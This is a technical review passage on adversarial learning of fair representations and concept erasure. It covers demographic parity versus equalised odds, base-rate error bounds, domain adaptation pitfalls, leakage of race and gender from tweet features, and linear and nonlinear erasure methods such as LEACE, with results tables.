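Edwards and Storkey's model has a feature extractor, a label predictor and an adversary, as a DANN does, plus a decoder that reconstructs the original record from the features. The decoder keeps the features useful for tasks other than the one the model is trained on. Training alternates between improving the adversary and updating the other networks against it, without a gradient reversal layer. To keep the adversary's gradients useful, Edwards and Storkey also tried pausing its training when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the other networks' training when its accuracy fell below one such as 60%. This sometimes improved the results.

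They aimed for demographic parity and proved that the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions is at most half the H-divergence between the groups' features. This follows almost directly from the definition, because half the H-divergence is the largest such difference that any classifier in H can produce, and the label predictor is one of those classifiers. If the classifier in H that best tells the groups apart outputs 1 for 60% of the men and 50% of the women, no label predictor in H can favour men by more than 10 points. Unlike the bound on target error, this one has no β term. However, a trained adversary may perform much worse than the best classifier in H, in which case the true limit is higher than the adversary's performance suggests.

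The baseline was an older method that describes each person by probabilities of belonging to various clusters. The score was accuracy minus t times the parity gap, with t ranging from 0 to 3. With 100 random settings per method and five splits of the data, the adversarial model scored higher on Adult at every t, and the difference was statistically significant for most values. It also scored higher on about 100,000 hospital records, where the task was to predict readmission and the protected attribute was whether the patient was white.

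Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, pointed out that the adversary can have its own training data. This is useful when a company knows the gender of only a few users. The choice of data also affects which kind of fairness the adversary promotes. Training it on people of all incomes promotes demographic parity. Training it only on high earners promotes equal true positive rates, because the adversary then penalises differences between men and women only within that class. Similarly, training it only on low earners promotes equal false positive rates.

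The experiments on Adult, which used gradient reversal, agreed with this. Without an adversary, accuracy was 82.3%, the parity gap was 19.1 points, and the gaps in correct predictions were 5.9 points among high earners and 10.8 among low earners. Training the adversary on high earners did most to close the first of these two accuracy gaps, and training it on low earners did most to close the second. Equal numbers of men and women made the adversary's effect stronger and more consistent between runs, though accuracy also fell further. Even 500 examples, 1.5% of the training data, had a clear effect. (The paper says that 16.5% of the women were high earners, but this conflicts with its own statement that women made up 15% of high earners. The figure of 11% fits.)

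### An adversary that reads the prediction

The best-known method of this kind moves the adversary from the features to the output. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) trained an adversary to predict gender from the model's predicted probability of a high income. This is not strictly a DANN, and the requirement on the model is weaker, because the features may still reveal gender as long as the prediction doesn't. As a result, nobody can safely reuse the features for a different prediction. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) wanted to protect people from third parties whose aims were unknown, so they kept the adversary on the features in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*.

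The adversary's inputs depend on the definition of fairness. It receives only the prediction for demographic parity, and both the prediction and the true label for equalised odds. In the test data of Zhang and colleagues, men make up 85% of high earners and 61% of low earners, so the true label alone gives the adversary some information about gender. The predictor can't change that, but it can stop its prediction from adding more. If it succeeds, the prediction is independent of gender within each income class, as equalised odds requires.

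Their second change concerns the update. Let g be the gradient of the label loss with respect to the predictor's parameters, and h the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same parameters. Each step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to

g − proj_h g − αh

where proj_h g = (g·h / h·h) h is the part of g that lies along h, and α is the adversarial weight. Without the middle term, this is ordinary gradient reversal. An invented example with two parameters, g = (3, 1), h = (1, 0) and a learning rate of 0.01 shows the difference:

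| Update | Direction before the minus sign | Change in label loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal, α = 0.2 | (2.8, 1) | −0.094 | −0.028 |
| With projection, α = 0.2 | (−0.2, 1) | −0.004 | +0.002 |
| With projection, α = 1 | (−1, 1) | +0.020 | +0.010 |

In the first row the adversary's loss falls, so the step helps the adversary even though its gradient is reversed. The same happened in the one-feature DANN with λ = 0.5. Projection prevents this for any positive α if the steps are small, but it slows learning, and with α = 1 the label loss rises. The formula also removes the part of g along h when the two gradients point in opposite directions, even though following g would make the adversary worse in that case.

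Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with artificial data. The protected attribute r is 0 or 1, and the only other input, u, is a noisy measurement that is higher by 1 on average when r is 1. An ordinary model learned the score 0.7u + 0.7r. Deleting r would not make the model fair, because u also carries information about r, and the model needed r to cancel that influence. With an adversary for demographic parity, the score became 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, which depends only on u − r. This difference has the same distribution in both groups.

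They also applied the method to analogies between words, where the protected variable is a position on a scale from male to female. For the analogy "he is to she as doctor is to", the original model ranked "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée" highest. The debiased model still ranked "nurse" first, which was the closest word to "doctor" regardless of the analogy, but "obstetrician" and "pediatrician" came next.

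Zhang and colleagues prove that the prediction satisfies the chosen definition of fairness if both networks converge and the adversary is strong enough. The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's parameters and concave in the predictor's, which they acknowledge is false for most neural networks. Their first models often came closer to demographic parity than to the equalised odds they wanted. They solved this by raising α in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps and reducing the step size, but they describe the training as "hard to get right and often touchy".

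### Error rates by sex on Adult

For the census data, Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple predictor, and aimed for equalised odds. The first two rows below are their results on 16,281 test records, and the others are calculated from the counts they published.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
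| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| All errors | 7.1% | 10.6% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Predicted to be high earners | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Share of those predictions that were right | 73.0% | 51.1% | 74.7% | 77.5% |

The method achieved its goal. The remaining differences between women and men in the first two rows are not statistically significant (p = 0.25 and 0.62), and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%.

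The debiased model's false negative rates became equal almost entirely because it got worse for men. It missed 222 more high-earning men than the original model did, and found only two more of the 590 high-earning women. It also wrongly classified 193 more low-earning women as high earners. Women made up a third of the test set but accounted for 191 of the 249 additional errors. Before debiasing, a prediction of high income was about as reliable for women as for men, but afterwards it was right only half the time for women. A lender that relied on these predictions would approve more women, but many of the additional loans would go to women who could not afford them, which does not count as unfair under equalised odds.

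The method became a standard tool, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025) lists it among the methods in the fairness toolkit AIF360. It has not always worked as well for other researchers. In a rerun on Adult, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) obtained an accuracy of 81.6%, a parity gap of 16.3 points (standard deviation 7.5) and an equalised odds gap of 14.2 points (standard deviation 8.6). Its own method, which adds a fairness penalty to the loss instead of an adversary, reached 83.0% accuracy with gaps of 2.1 and 2.4 points. Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, which may explain some of the difference, but such large variation between runs is a problem even without the comparison.

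### The base-rate bound

The main theoretical objection is that a classifier using exactly invariant features must make errors whenever the groups have different base rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, and the proof for a binary label takes only a few lines.

Let π₀ and π₁ be the two base rates. Invariant features guarantee demographic parity, so both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate q. If 70 of 100 people have the label and the classifier gives it to only 50, it must be wrong about at least 20 of them. In general, the error rate in group a is at least |π_a − q|. Adding the two groups gives

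error₀ + error₁ ≥ |π₀ − q| + |π₁ − q| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

With base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.4. If q is 0.5, each group has an error rate of at least 0.2. If q is 0.3, the second group can have no errors, but the first has an error rate of at least 0.4. Whatever q is, at least one group's error rate is 0.2 or more.

The argument doesn't depend on the adversary, so it applies to every method that achieves demographic parity. The bound is on the sum of the two groups' error rates, which gives the groups equal weight whatever their sizes. If the second group is small, overall accuracy can stay high while that group has a high error rate. If parity holds only approximately, the bound falls by the size of the remaining gap, so a parity gap of 0.1 would lower the minimum from 0.4 to 0.3.

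The bound counts every disagreement with the recorded label as an error, which is reasonable for income. But if the labels are a company's past hiring decisions, the goal may be to disagree with some of them.

Zhao and Gordon tested the effect on Adult, with an adversary that read the features of a network with three hidden layers:

| Adversarial weight | Overall error | Men's error plus women's error | Difference between the two | Parity gap |
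|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

They take the rising errors as confirmation of the theory. The results are consistent with it, but the bound explains little of the increase. The base rates in their data are 0.310 and 0.113, so perfect parity requires the errors to sum to at least 0.197, and the network without an adversary was already at 0.275. A classifier that makes this many mistakes has room to reduce the parity gap by changing which people it gets wrong. With a weight of 5, the gap fell by more than four fifths, while the sum of the errors rose by only 0.020. Most of the increase came in the last step, when the sum rose by another 0.065 and the gap barely changed. This looks more like the effect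 of giving the adversary too much weight than an unavoidable trade-off. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which too high a weight may turn the predictions into useless noise, since a coin flip would satisfy the constraint.

Zhao and Gordon also prove that invariant features give the groups similar error rates if the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups and the labels contain little noise. The experiment offers little support for this, since the difference between men's and women's error rates fell from 0.115 to 0.106 and then rose to 0.112.

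### Alignment without target labels

The same argument applies to a source and a target domain, except that training keeps the source error low, so nearly all the unavoidable error falls on the target. With base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, invariant features and no source errors, the classifier must misclassify at least 40% of the target examples. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a related bound and looked for its effect in digit recognition. They trained DANNs to transfer between MNIST, USPS and SVHN, in which the ten digits are not equally common. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source training data kept improving.

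Problems can also arise when base rates are equal. The same paper gives a one-dimensional counterexample in which half the examples in each domain are positive. Source examples are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 above −1/2. Target examples are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 below 3/2. Predicting 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, classifies every example in both domains correctly.

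Now suppose that the feature extractor adds 1 to each source example and subtracts 1 from each target example. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no adversary can tell them apart. But the source example at −0.2, with label 1, and the target example at 1.8, with label 0, both move to 0.8. The source and target labels are opposite everywhere between 0 and 1, so any classifier is wrong about exactly one of the domains at each point, and its error rates on the two domains add up to 1. In the original theorem's terms, the feature extractor reduced the divergence to 0 and raised β from 0 to 1. The swapped film and book reviews end with the same two values, but here a simple rule classified both domains correctly before the alignment.

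The feature extractor could align the domains better by replacing each target example x with its mirror image, 2 − x. The domains would again coincide, and now their labels would agree. Both solutions do equally well on the DANN's objective, because both have perfect source accuracy and leave the adversary unable to tell the domains apart. Determining which one is right would require target labels.

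Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, make the same point using an example with two input variables. Each lies between −1 and 1, and the label depends only on whether the second is positive. The variables always have opposite signs in the source domain and the same sign in the target domain. Each variable on its own predicts the source label perfectly and has the same distribution in both domains, so the adversary gives the network no reason to avoid the first variable, which is a shortcut. The network's accuracy in the target domain will be 100% if it keeps the second variable and 0% if it keeps the first.

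The difficulty comes from the source domain's *support*, the set of inputs that can occur in it. No source example has two variables with the same sign, so the source data cannot show what the label should be when the signs agree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states the general principle that making two distributions look similar cannot create labels where the source has no information.

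Forcing the source and target distributions to match can do harm when the source covers the target. If every kind of target input also occurs in the source, with the same correct labels, a flexible network with enough source data needs no adaptation, however much the frequencies differ. Johansson and colleagues tested this case by using all ten MNIST digits as the source and removing more and more digits from the target. Ordinary training should do well here, but the DANN became steadily worse as they removed digits. When they froze its features and fitted a new label predictor using target labels, accuracy was nearly as good as with full training on the target. The features still contained the information needed to recognise the digits, but the alignment had moved them to where the source-trained label predictor misclassified them.

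This problem is less serious for income prediction, because the training data include the incomes of both men and women. A feature extractor that mapped high-earning women to the same features as low-earning men would increase the label loss. But the base-rate bound applies whether or not both groups have labels.

### Reweighting the source

If class frequencies differ between the two domains, one remedy is to correct for the difference before comparing features. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) weight each source example by the frequency of its class in the target divided by the frequency of that class in the source. If 70% of source examples and 30% of target examples are positive, each positive source example gets a weight of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and each negative one gets 0.7/0.3, or 2.33.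 With these weights in its loss, the adversary can no longer use class frequencies to identify the domain.

The method estimates the target's unknown class frequencies from the classifier's predictions. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of positives in the source and wrongly flags 10% of negatives. If it has the same error rates in the target and predicts "positive" for 34% of the examples there, the true share of positives p must satisfy 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.34, which gives p = 0.3. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. The method updates the weights after each pass through the data.

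This depends on *generalised label shift*, the assumption that examples of the same class have the same distribution of features in both domains. The classifier must also respond differently to different classes, or the equations have no unique solution. Matching the reweighted distributions is guaranteed to align the classes only under a further condition, such as each class occupying its own region of the feature space, with that region the same in both domains. The one-dimensional counterexample violates that condition. Each of its classes is equally common in both domains, so all the weights are 1 and reweighting changes nothing.

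On standard benchmarks, where the classes are fairly balanced, reweighting improved the DANN by between 1.2 and 2.7 points. The gains were larger when Tachet des Combes and colleagues discarded 70% of the source examples from half the classes. On Office-Home, a network without adaptation then scored 51.3%, the DANN 51.8% and the reweighted DANN 57.6%, so the ordinary adversary barely helped. With the true weights instead of estimated ones, accuracy reached 60.9%. These figures are the best test accuracies reached during training, which can't be identified without target labels, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the estimated weights approach the true ones.

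### An adversary for each label

Income prediction allows a more direct remedy because the training data has income labels for both men and women. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) train one adversary on the high earners and another on the low earners. Each predicts gender from the features of people in its class. If both fail completely, the features satisfy the condition for equalised odds, which still allows men and women to receive positive predictions at different rates.

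The base-rate bound then no longer forces any errors. With base rates of 0.7 and 0.3 again, and a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups, each group has an error rate of 0.1. The sum is 0.2, half the minimum under demographic parity. The classifier gives positive predictions to 66% of the first group and 34% of the second. This 32-point gap is smaller than the 40-point gap in base rates, and Zhao and colleagues prove it can never be larger.

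Conditioning alone doesn't make a classifier accurate, since a coin flip also satisfies equalised odds. Their label loss therefore gives high and low earners equal weight. Under equalised odds, both groups have the same false positive and false negative rates, and each group's overall error rate is a weighted average of the two, so keeping both rates low protects both groups. In their experiments, the method had a better trade-off than the other methods on a balanced dataset. On an imbalanced one, it was the only method to equalise the groups' error rates, but it lost accuracy. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws a similar distinction from a wider set of results, reporting that equalising rates of positive predictions tends to reduce accuracy, while equalising error rates often reduces it only slightly.

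The newest evidence comes from Parikh and colleagues, who compared both kinds of invariance on five tables of personal data and two chest X-ray tasks. For the tables they used normalizing flows, networks that can match the groups' distributions without an adversary. Their results for Adult show the conflict clearly:

| Features | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Gap in the reliability of positive predictions |
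|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Invariant overall | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Invariant within each class | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Overall invariance nearly removed the parity gap but made the equalised odds gap worse than with no intervention. Invariance within each class gave much better accuracy and nearly equal error rates, but it more than doubled the gap in reliability. Zhang and colleagues' model had the same problem with its predictions about women. This problem is hard to avoid when base rates differ. In the example with base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, a positive prediction is right 95% of the time in the first group and 79% in the second, even though the two groups have identical error rates.

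Invariance within a class can also hide real differences. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more severe, on average, among the patients of one group. To give both groups the same distribution of features, the network must represent patients with different degrees of illness as if they were alike. But this kind of invariance still holds when base rates change, as long as the examples within each class stay the same. Overall invariance, by contrast, could fail if more women became high earners, even if the model did not change.

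Parikh and colleagues also found that most well-known methods do not remove demographic information from the features. They suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from adversarial training because the removal was incomplete. Zhao and Gordon's results on Adult can't settle this, because they include the difference in predictions between men and women but no probe of the features.

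## Tweets: whether a defeated adversary proves that demographic traces are gone

Features can still reveal a protected attribute even when the adversary does no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested for this by training a probe on the finished features. In their main example, the adversary identified the writer's race correctly 49.0% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The probe, with the same architecture and data, was right 56.0% of the time.

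### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg were worried about decisions on credit, insurance and hiring, but they knew of no public collection of texts used in such decisions with the labels they needed. They instead used tweets and two harmless tasks whose labels could be derived from the tweets themselves. In the sentiment task, the emojis in a tweet determine whether it is labeled positive or negative, and the classifier sees the tweet without them. In the mention task, the classifier predicts whether the tweet originally mentioned another user.

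The race labels come from a collection of 59.2 million tweets. An earlier model had estimated each author's race from location and vocabulary, and Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets with a confidence above 80%. The label therefore records whether a tweet resembles African-American English or Standard American English, so the wording necessarily reveals it. For gender and age (18 to 34, or older), they used tweets by 436 people whose LinkedIn profiles annotators had checked. Each training set has at least 160,000 tweets, with another 10,000 for testing. Both groups have equal base rates, so the base-rate bound doesn't force any errors here.

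The feature extractor is an LSTM, a network that reads the words in order and updates a vector after each one. The final vector is the tweet's features. The label predictor and the adversary each have one hidden layer of 300 units, and a gradient reversal layer with λ = 1 precedes the adversary. These are the results, in percent:

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, without → with adversary | Probe accuracy, without → with adversary | Network trained to predict the attribute |
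|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 → 64.7 | 64.5 → 56.0 | 83.9 |
| Mention, race | 81.2 → 81.5 | 71.5 → 63.1 | 83.9 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 → 75.6 | 60.1 → 58.5 | 67.7 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 → 72.5 | 59.4 → 57.3 | 64.8 |

The adversary's accuracy was around 50% in all four cases, so by that measure adversarial training worked equally well in each. The probe's accuracy differed widely, though. Adversarial training reduced its margin over guessing by more than half for race in the sentiment task, but by only about a sixth for gender.

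The leakage is uneven, so some tweets reveal more than the 56% average suggests. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times and trained ten probes. At least nine of the ten agreed on 946 of the test tweets, and they were right about 776 of those, or 82%. If the probes had been guessing independently, at least nine would have agreed on only about 215 of 10,000 tweets, and they would have been right about half of those. The correctly identified tweets included spellings such as "Naw" and a wish to be tan again.

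### Why the adversary and the probe disagree

The adversary has to keep adjusting because the feature extractor changes the features at every step, whereas the probe can train on frozen features for as long as necessary.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can end up. Let the group g be +1 or −1, and let the network have a single feature f = a·g. The adversary computes the score b·f and predicts +1 if the score is positive. Let s be the probability it gives to the wrong group. With λ = 1 and no label loss, each training step is

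a ← a − μsb

b ← b + μsa

These updates never bring a and b to rest at zero. Squaring and adding them shows that a² + b² grows by a factor of 1 + μ²s² at each step, so the pair (a, b) circles around zero:

| a | b | Adversary's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, falling | positive, rising | 100% | 100% |
| negative, falling | positive, falling | 0% | 100% |
| negative, rising | negative, falling | 100% | 100% |
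| positive, rising | negative, rising | 0% | 100% |

If the weights are small, the adversary's accuracy averages close to 50% over a full circle, yet a probe can identify the group perfectly except at the instants when a is exactly 0. A real network has hundreds of features, which may be at different points of the circle, so the adversary's accuracy could stay near 50% instead of rising and falling over each circle. Elazar and Goldberg did not test this explanation, but they saw the adversary's accuracy fluctuate around chance for the rest of training.

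An adversary may also miss demographic traces because its capacity is too limited. Suppose a feature is 0 for every man and either −1 or +1 for every woman. An adversary that can only compare the feature with a single threshold will miss most of this difference, but one with a hidden layer can learn it easily. Capacity alone cannot explain the result on tweets, though, because the probe there was no larger than the adversary.

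The feature extractor can also defeat an adversary by weakening the most obvious cues and leaving the others. Elazar and Goldberg found some evidence of this. Tweets that probes consistently identified contained significantly rarer words than tweets on which the probes split evenly. They attribute this to rare words getting too few updates during training to lose their association with a group. However, most of the leakage came from the LSTM. The probe scored 67.8% when they combined the LSTM of a leaky network with the word vectors of a well-protected one, compared with 59.3% for the opposite combination.

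Overfitting does not explain the remaining traces. If the feature extractor had only learned to hide the attribute in its training tweets, a probe trained and tested on those tweets should have failed, but such probes scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. On 166,000 new tweets from the same collection, the probe for race reached 59.7%, higher than on the original test tweets.

### Stronger adversaries

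An obvious remedy is to strengthen the adversary. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, values of λ up to 5, and several adversaries at once with different random starting weights. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent for some of these settings. In the last column, 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one group, and 80% of the tweets with the other sentiment came from the other group.

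| Adversary | Race | Gender | Age | Race, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 | 73.5 |
| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 60.6 |
| One, 8,000 units | 57.1 | 55.4 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| One, λ = 1.5 | 57.4 | 54.9 | 56.8 | 68.2 |
| One, λ = 5 | task not learned | 56.5 | 53.2 | task not learned |
| Five, 300 units each | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 | 58.6 |

Five adversaries did better than one in every column, but they made training less stable and reduced task accuracy, from 76.8% to 71.5% on the skewed data. With ten adversaries, the network could not learn the task. A larger adversary or a higher λ helped in some cases and hurt in others. For age, the probe's accuracy was 54.3% with a 500-unit adversary and 60.2% with a 5,000-unit one, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of size. Since no setting removed all the leakage, Elazar and Goldberg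 recommend checking for it with a separately trained probe, preferably on unseen data, instead of trusting the adversary's score.

### New authors and new kinds of text

The probe's score can also mislead. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) asked whether the patterns behind the leakage exist outside the original tweets. A probe might learn that one man with many tweets in the collection often writes about a certain football club, which doesn't help it predict anyone else's gender.

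They repeated the gender and age experiments with the mention task, and made sure no author appeared in both the training and test data. After adversarial training, the probes scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age, still significantly above guessing. On tweets by 100 other people, the gender probe scored 52.6%, not significantly different from guessing. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, the probes stayed within two points of 50%, except for age in blogs, at 55.1%.

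When the network was trained without an adversary, a probe could predict age from its features with 67.9% accuracy on the original collection, but with only 50.3% to 51.0% accuracy on the other kinds of text. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage reflected chance patterns in one sample, which would not bias the classifier's decisions on new text. Adversarial training therefore had little real bias to remove in these two experiments.

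This is a good argument for testing probes on new authors, but it has limits. Barrett and colleagues did not test race, which leaked the most and which dialect reveals in any sample. They also trained their probes only on the original tweets. A probe trained on the features of blogs might still detect gender, and someone who wanted to identify bloggers would train such a probe. Barrett and colleagues say that their results do not bear on the main finding of 2018, that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute.

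### Adversaries forced to differ

Several adversaries are of little use if they all learn the same cue, so Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, penalized overlap between the adversaries' hidden layers. For each pair of adversaries, the penalty is the sum of the squared products between the units of one and the units of the other. It is zero when the two adversaries' units respond to unrelated patterns.

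They used the same sentiment task with race as the attribute. Their model added two trainable layers to DeepMoji, a network trained on more than a billion tweets to predict emojis, and kept DeepMoji's own weights fixed. Elazar and Goldberg had predicted race from DeepMoji's features with 84.7% accuracy. The training data had the same 80% skew as before, and the test data were balanced. The gaps below are differences between the two groups in true positive and true negative rates, and the probes are linear. All numbers are percentages or percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

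| Method | Sentiment accuracy | True positive gap | True negative gap | Probe on features | Probe on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1 | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Three that must differ | 74.5 | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5 | 61.1 |
| Nullspace projection | 68.5 | 25.1 | 40.7 | 66.6 | 66.2 |

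Three ordinary adversaries were no better than one. Forcing the three to differ from each other reduced both gaps, and the true positive gap varied less between runs.

More importantly, adversarial training hardly changed how well a probe could predict race from the features (see the two probe columns), yet it more than halved the true positive gap. The adversaries apparently weakened the information that the label predictor relied on, but anyone with access to the features could still predict race from them.

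Accuracy rose because the test data were balanced. Race helps to predict sentiment in the skewed training data, but relying on it causes errors on balanced data. On test data with the same skew as the training data, the adversary might well have lowered accuracy.

### Erasing an attribute without an adversary

The last row of the table belongs to a different approach, which edits the features after training. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call it *iterative nullspace projection*. They train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Such a classifier multiplies the features x by a list of weights w and adds up the results, so it responds only to the part of x that lies along w. They delete that part:

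x ← x − (w·x / w·w) w

For example, with w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), w·x is 10 and w·w is 25. The new features are (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6), and their dot product with w is 0. That classifier can no longer predict the attribute, but another linear classifier may still predict it using a different direction. The procedure trains a new classifier on the edited features, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common group.

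The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of deletion to word vectors. A linear classifier could at first separate stereotypically male words from female ones perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after the deletions. A network with one hidden layer still scored 85.0%. On tweets with the 80% skew, the deletions reduced the true positive gap from 0.45 to 0.15 but also lowered sentiment accuracy from 84% to 67%.

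*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) does the same job in one step. The paper proves that no linear classifier can predict the group better than one that ignores the features if and only if every group has the same mean features. Equal means are enough because the usual losses are convex, so the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's mean score. A linear classifier's mean score for a group is its score for the group's mean features. If those means are equal, the classifier would do at least as well by giving everyone the same score.

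It is therefore enough to make the means equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible change to the features, measured by the average squared distance. For two groups, let δ be the difference between their means, m the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The edited features are

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Before the edit, the group means differ by δ. Substituting δ for x − m in the fraction gives 1, so the edit subtracts δ from the difference between the means, leaving 0. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the formula removes the part of x along δ. This method doesn't require training an adversary or choosing λ.

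But equal means are a weak condition. In the earlier example, where men have the value 0 and women −1 or +1 in equal numbers, both groups have a mean of 0. LEACE would change nothing, and a probe that squares the feature would identify everyone's gender. *TEMPER* (2026) reports nearly the same result in face recognition. LEACE reduced a linear probe's accuracy on gender from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a nonlinear probe scored 95.8% before and 96.0% after. Even the linear guarantee is limited, because *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that some linear scores can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when the means are equal. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can protect features against every nonlinear probe without damaging them, unless its users know in detail how the data arose.

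Linear erasure doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on biographies of people in 28 professions, using features from BERT, a language model from 2018. The edit lowered the accuracy of profession predictions from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the average gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier to the edited features, accuracy recovered to 78.1% but the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting therefore undid about two thirds of the improvement, even though linear classifiers still couldn't detect gender in the features.

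One likely reason is that the guarantee applies to the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that gender can be undetectable across all biographies but still detectable among the nurses, and the true positive gap compares men and women within each profession. This is the distinction between overall invariance and invariance within each class. In their tests on tweets and biographies, they therefore trained each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen class.

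Erasing an attribute can also remove information about the label when the two are correlated. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) varied how strongly gender and profession were correlated in the biographies, and found that LEACE removed more information about profession as the correlation grew. The paper proposes another linear eraser that avoids much of this loss and gives the same guarantee.

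### Erasure in current language models

Recent studies test removal with nonlinear probes and on larger models. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained several kinds of nonlinear probe to predict the race labels of tweets and the gender labels of biographies, and reported the best probe's score for each removal method. The methods they compared included nullspace projection and adversarial scrubbing, which fine-tunes the whole language model against an adversary. On a BERT model fine-tuned for the task, the best probe still scored 12 to 14 points above guessing after the best earlier method was applied.

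Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, has no adversary. It trains a series of small networks to reduce the statistical dependence, including nonlinear dependence, between the features and the attribute. It reduced the probes' accuracy to chance on all three tasks. The loss of task accuracy depended on the language model. With features from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, and with profession labels available during erasure, profession accuracy fell only slightly. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off between erasure and accuracy reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. That can only be part of the explanation, because the base-rate bound holds for any model if the proportions of men and women really do differ between professions.

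Simai and colleagues lost less accuracy with an autoencoder. Its decoder receives the person's gender separately, so the features don't need to contain gender for the decoder to reconstruct the original. A penalty on statistical dependence then pushes gender out of them. The comparison with Obliviator on biographies, with approximate figures, is as follows:

| Language model | Probe's accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
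|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Chance is about 56% here, so Llama's high profession accuracy comes with some leakage. Simai and colleagues prove that erasure is complete if the reconstruction is perfect and the features are independent of gender, but training may not achieve this. The proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is unlikely for professions. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness and that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

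All four language models date from 2024 or earlier, and these tests use frozen features for classification. Language models that make decisions by generating text raise further problems. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) studied hiring, where earlier work had found that simple instructions against bias worked well. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a limit on how many candidates to accept, brought back race and gender bias of up to 12%. According to the paper, the earlier erasure methods are hard to apply directly to such models because they often need a label for every token (a word or part of a word). A related technique, affine editing, finds a direction in the model's internal activations that represents race or gender and moves every activation to the same position along it. Like the linear erasers,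 it leaves information encoded in other directions intact.

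## Gender in generated dialogue

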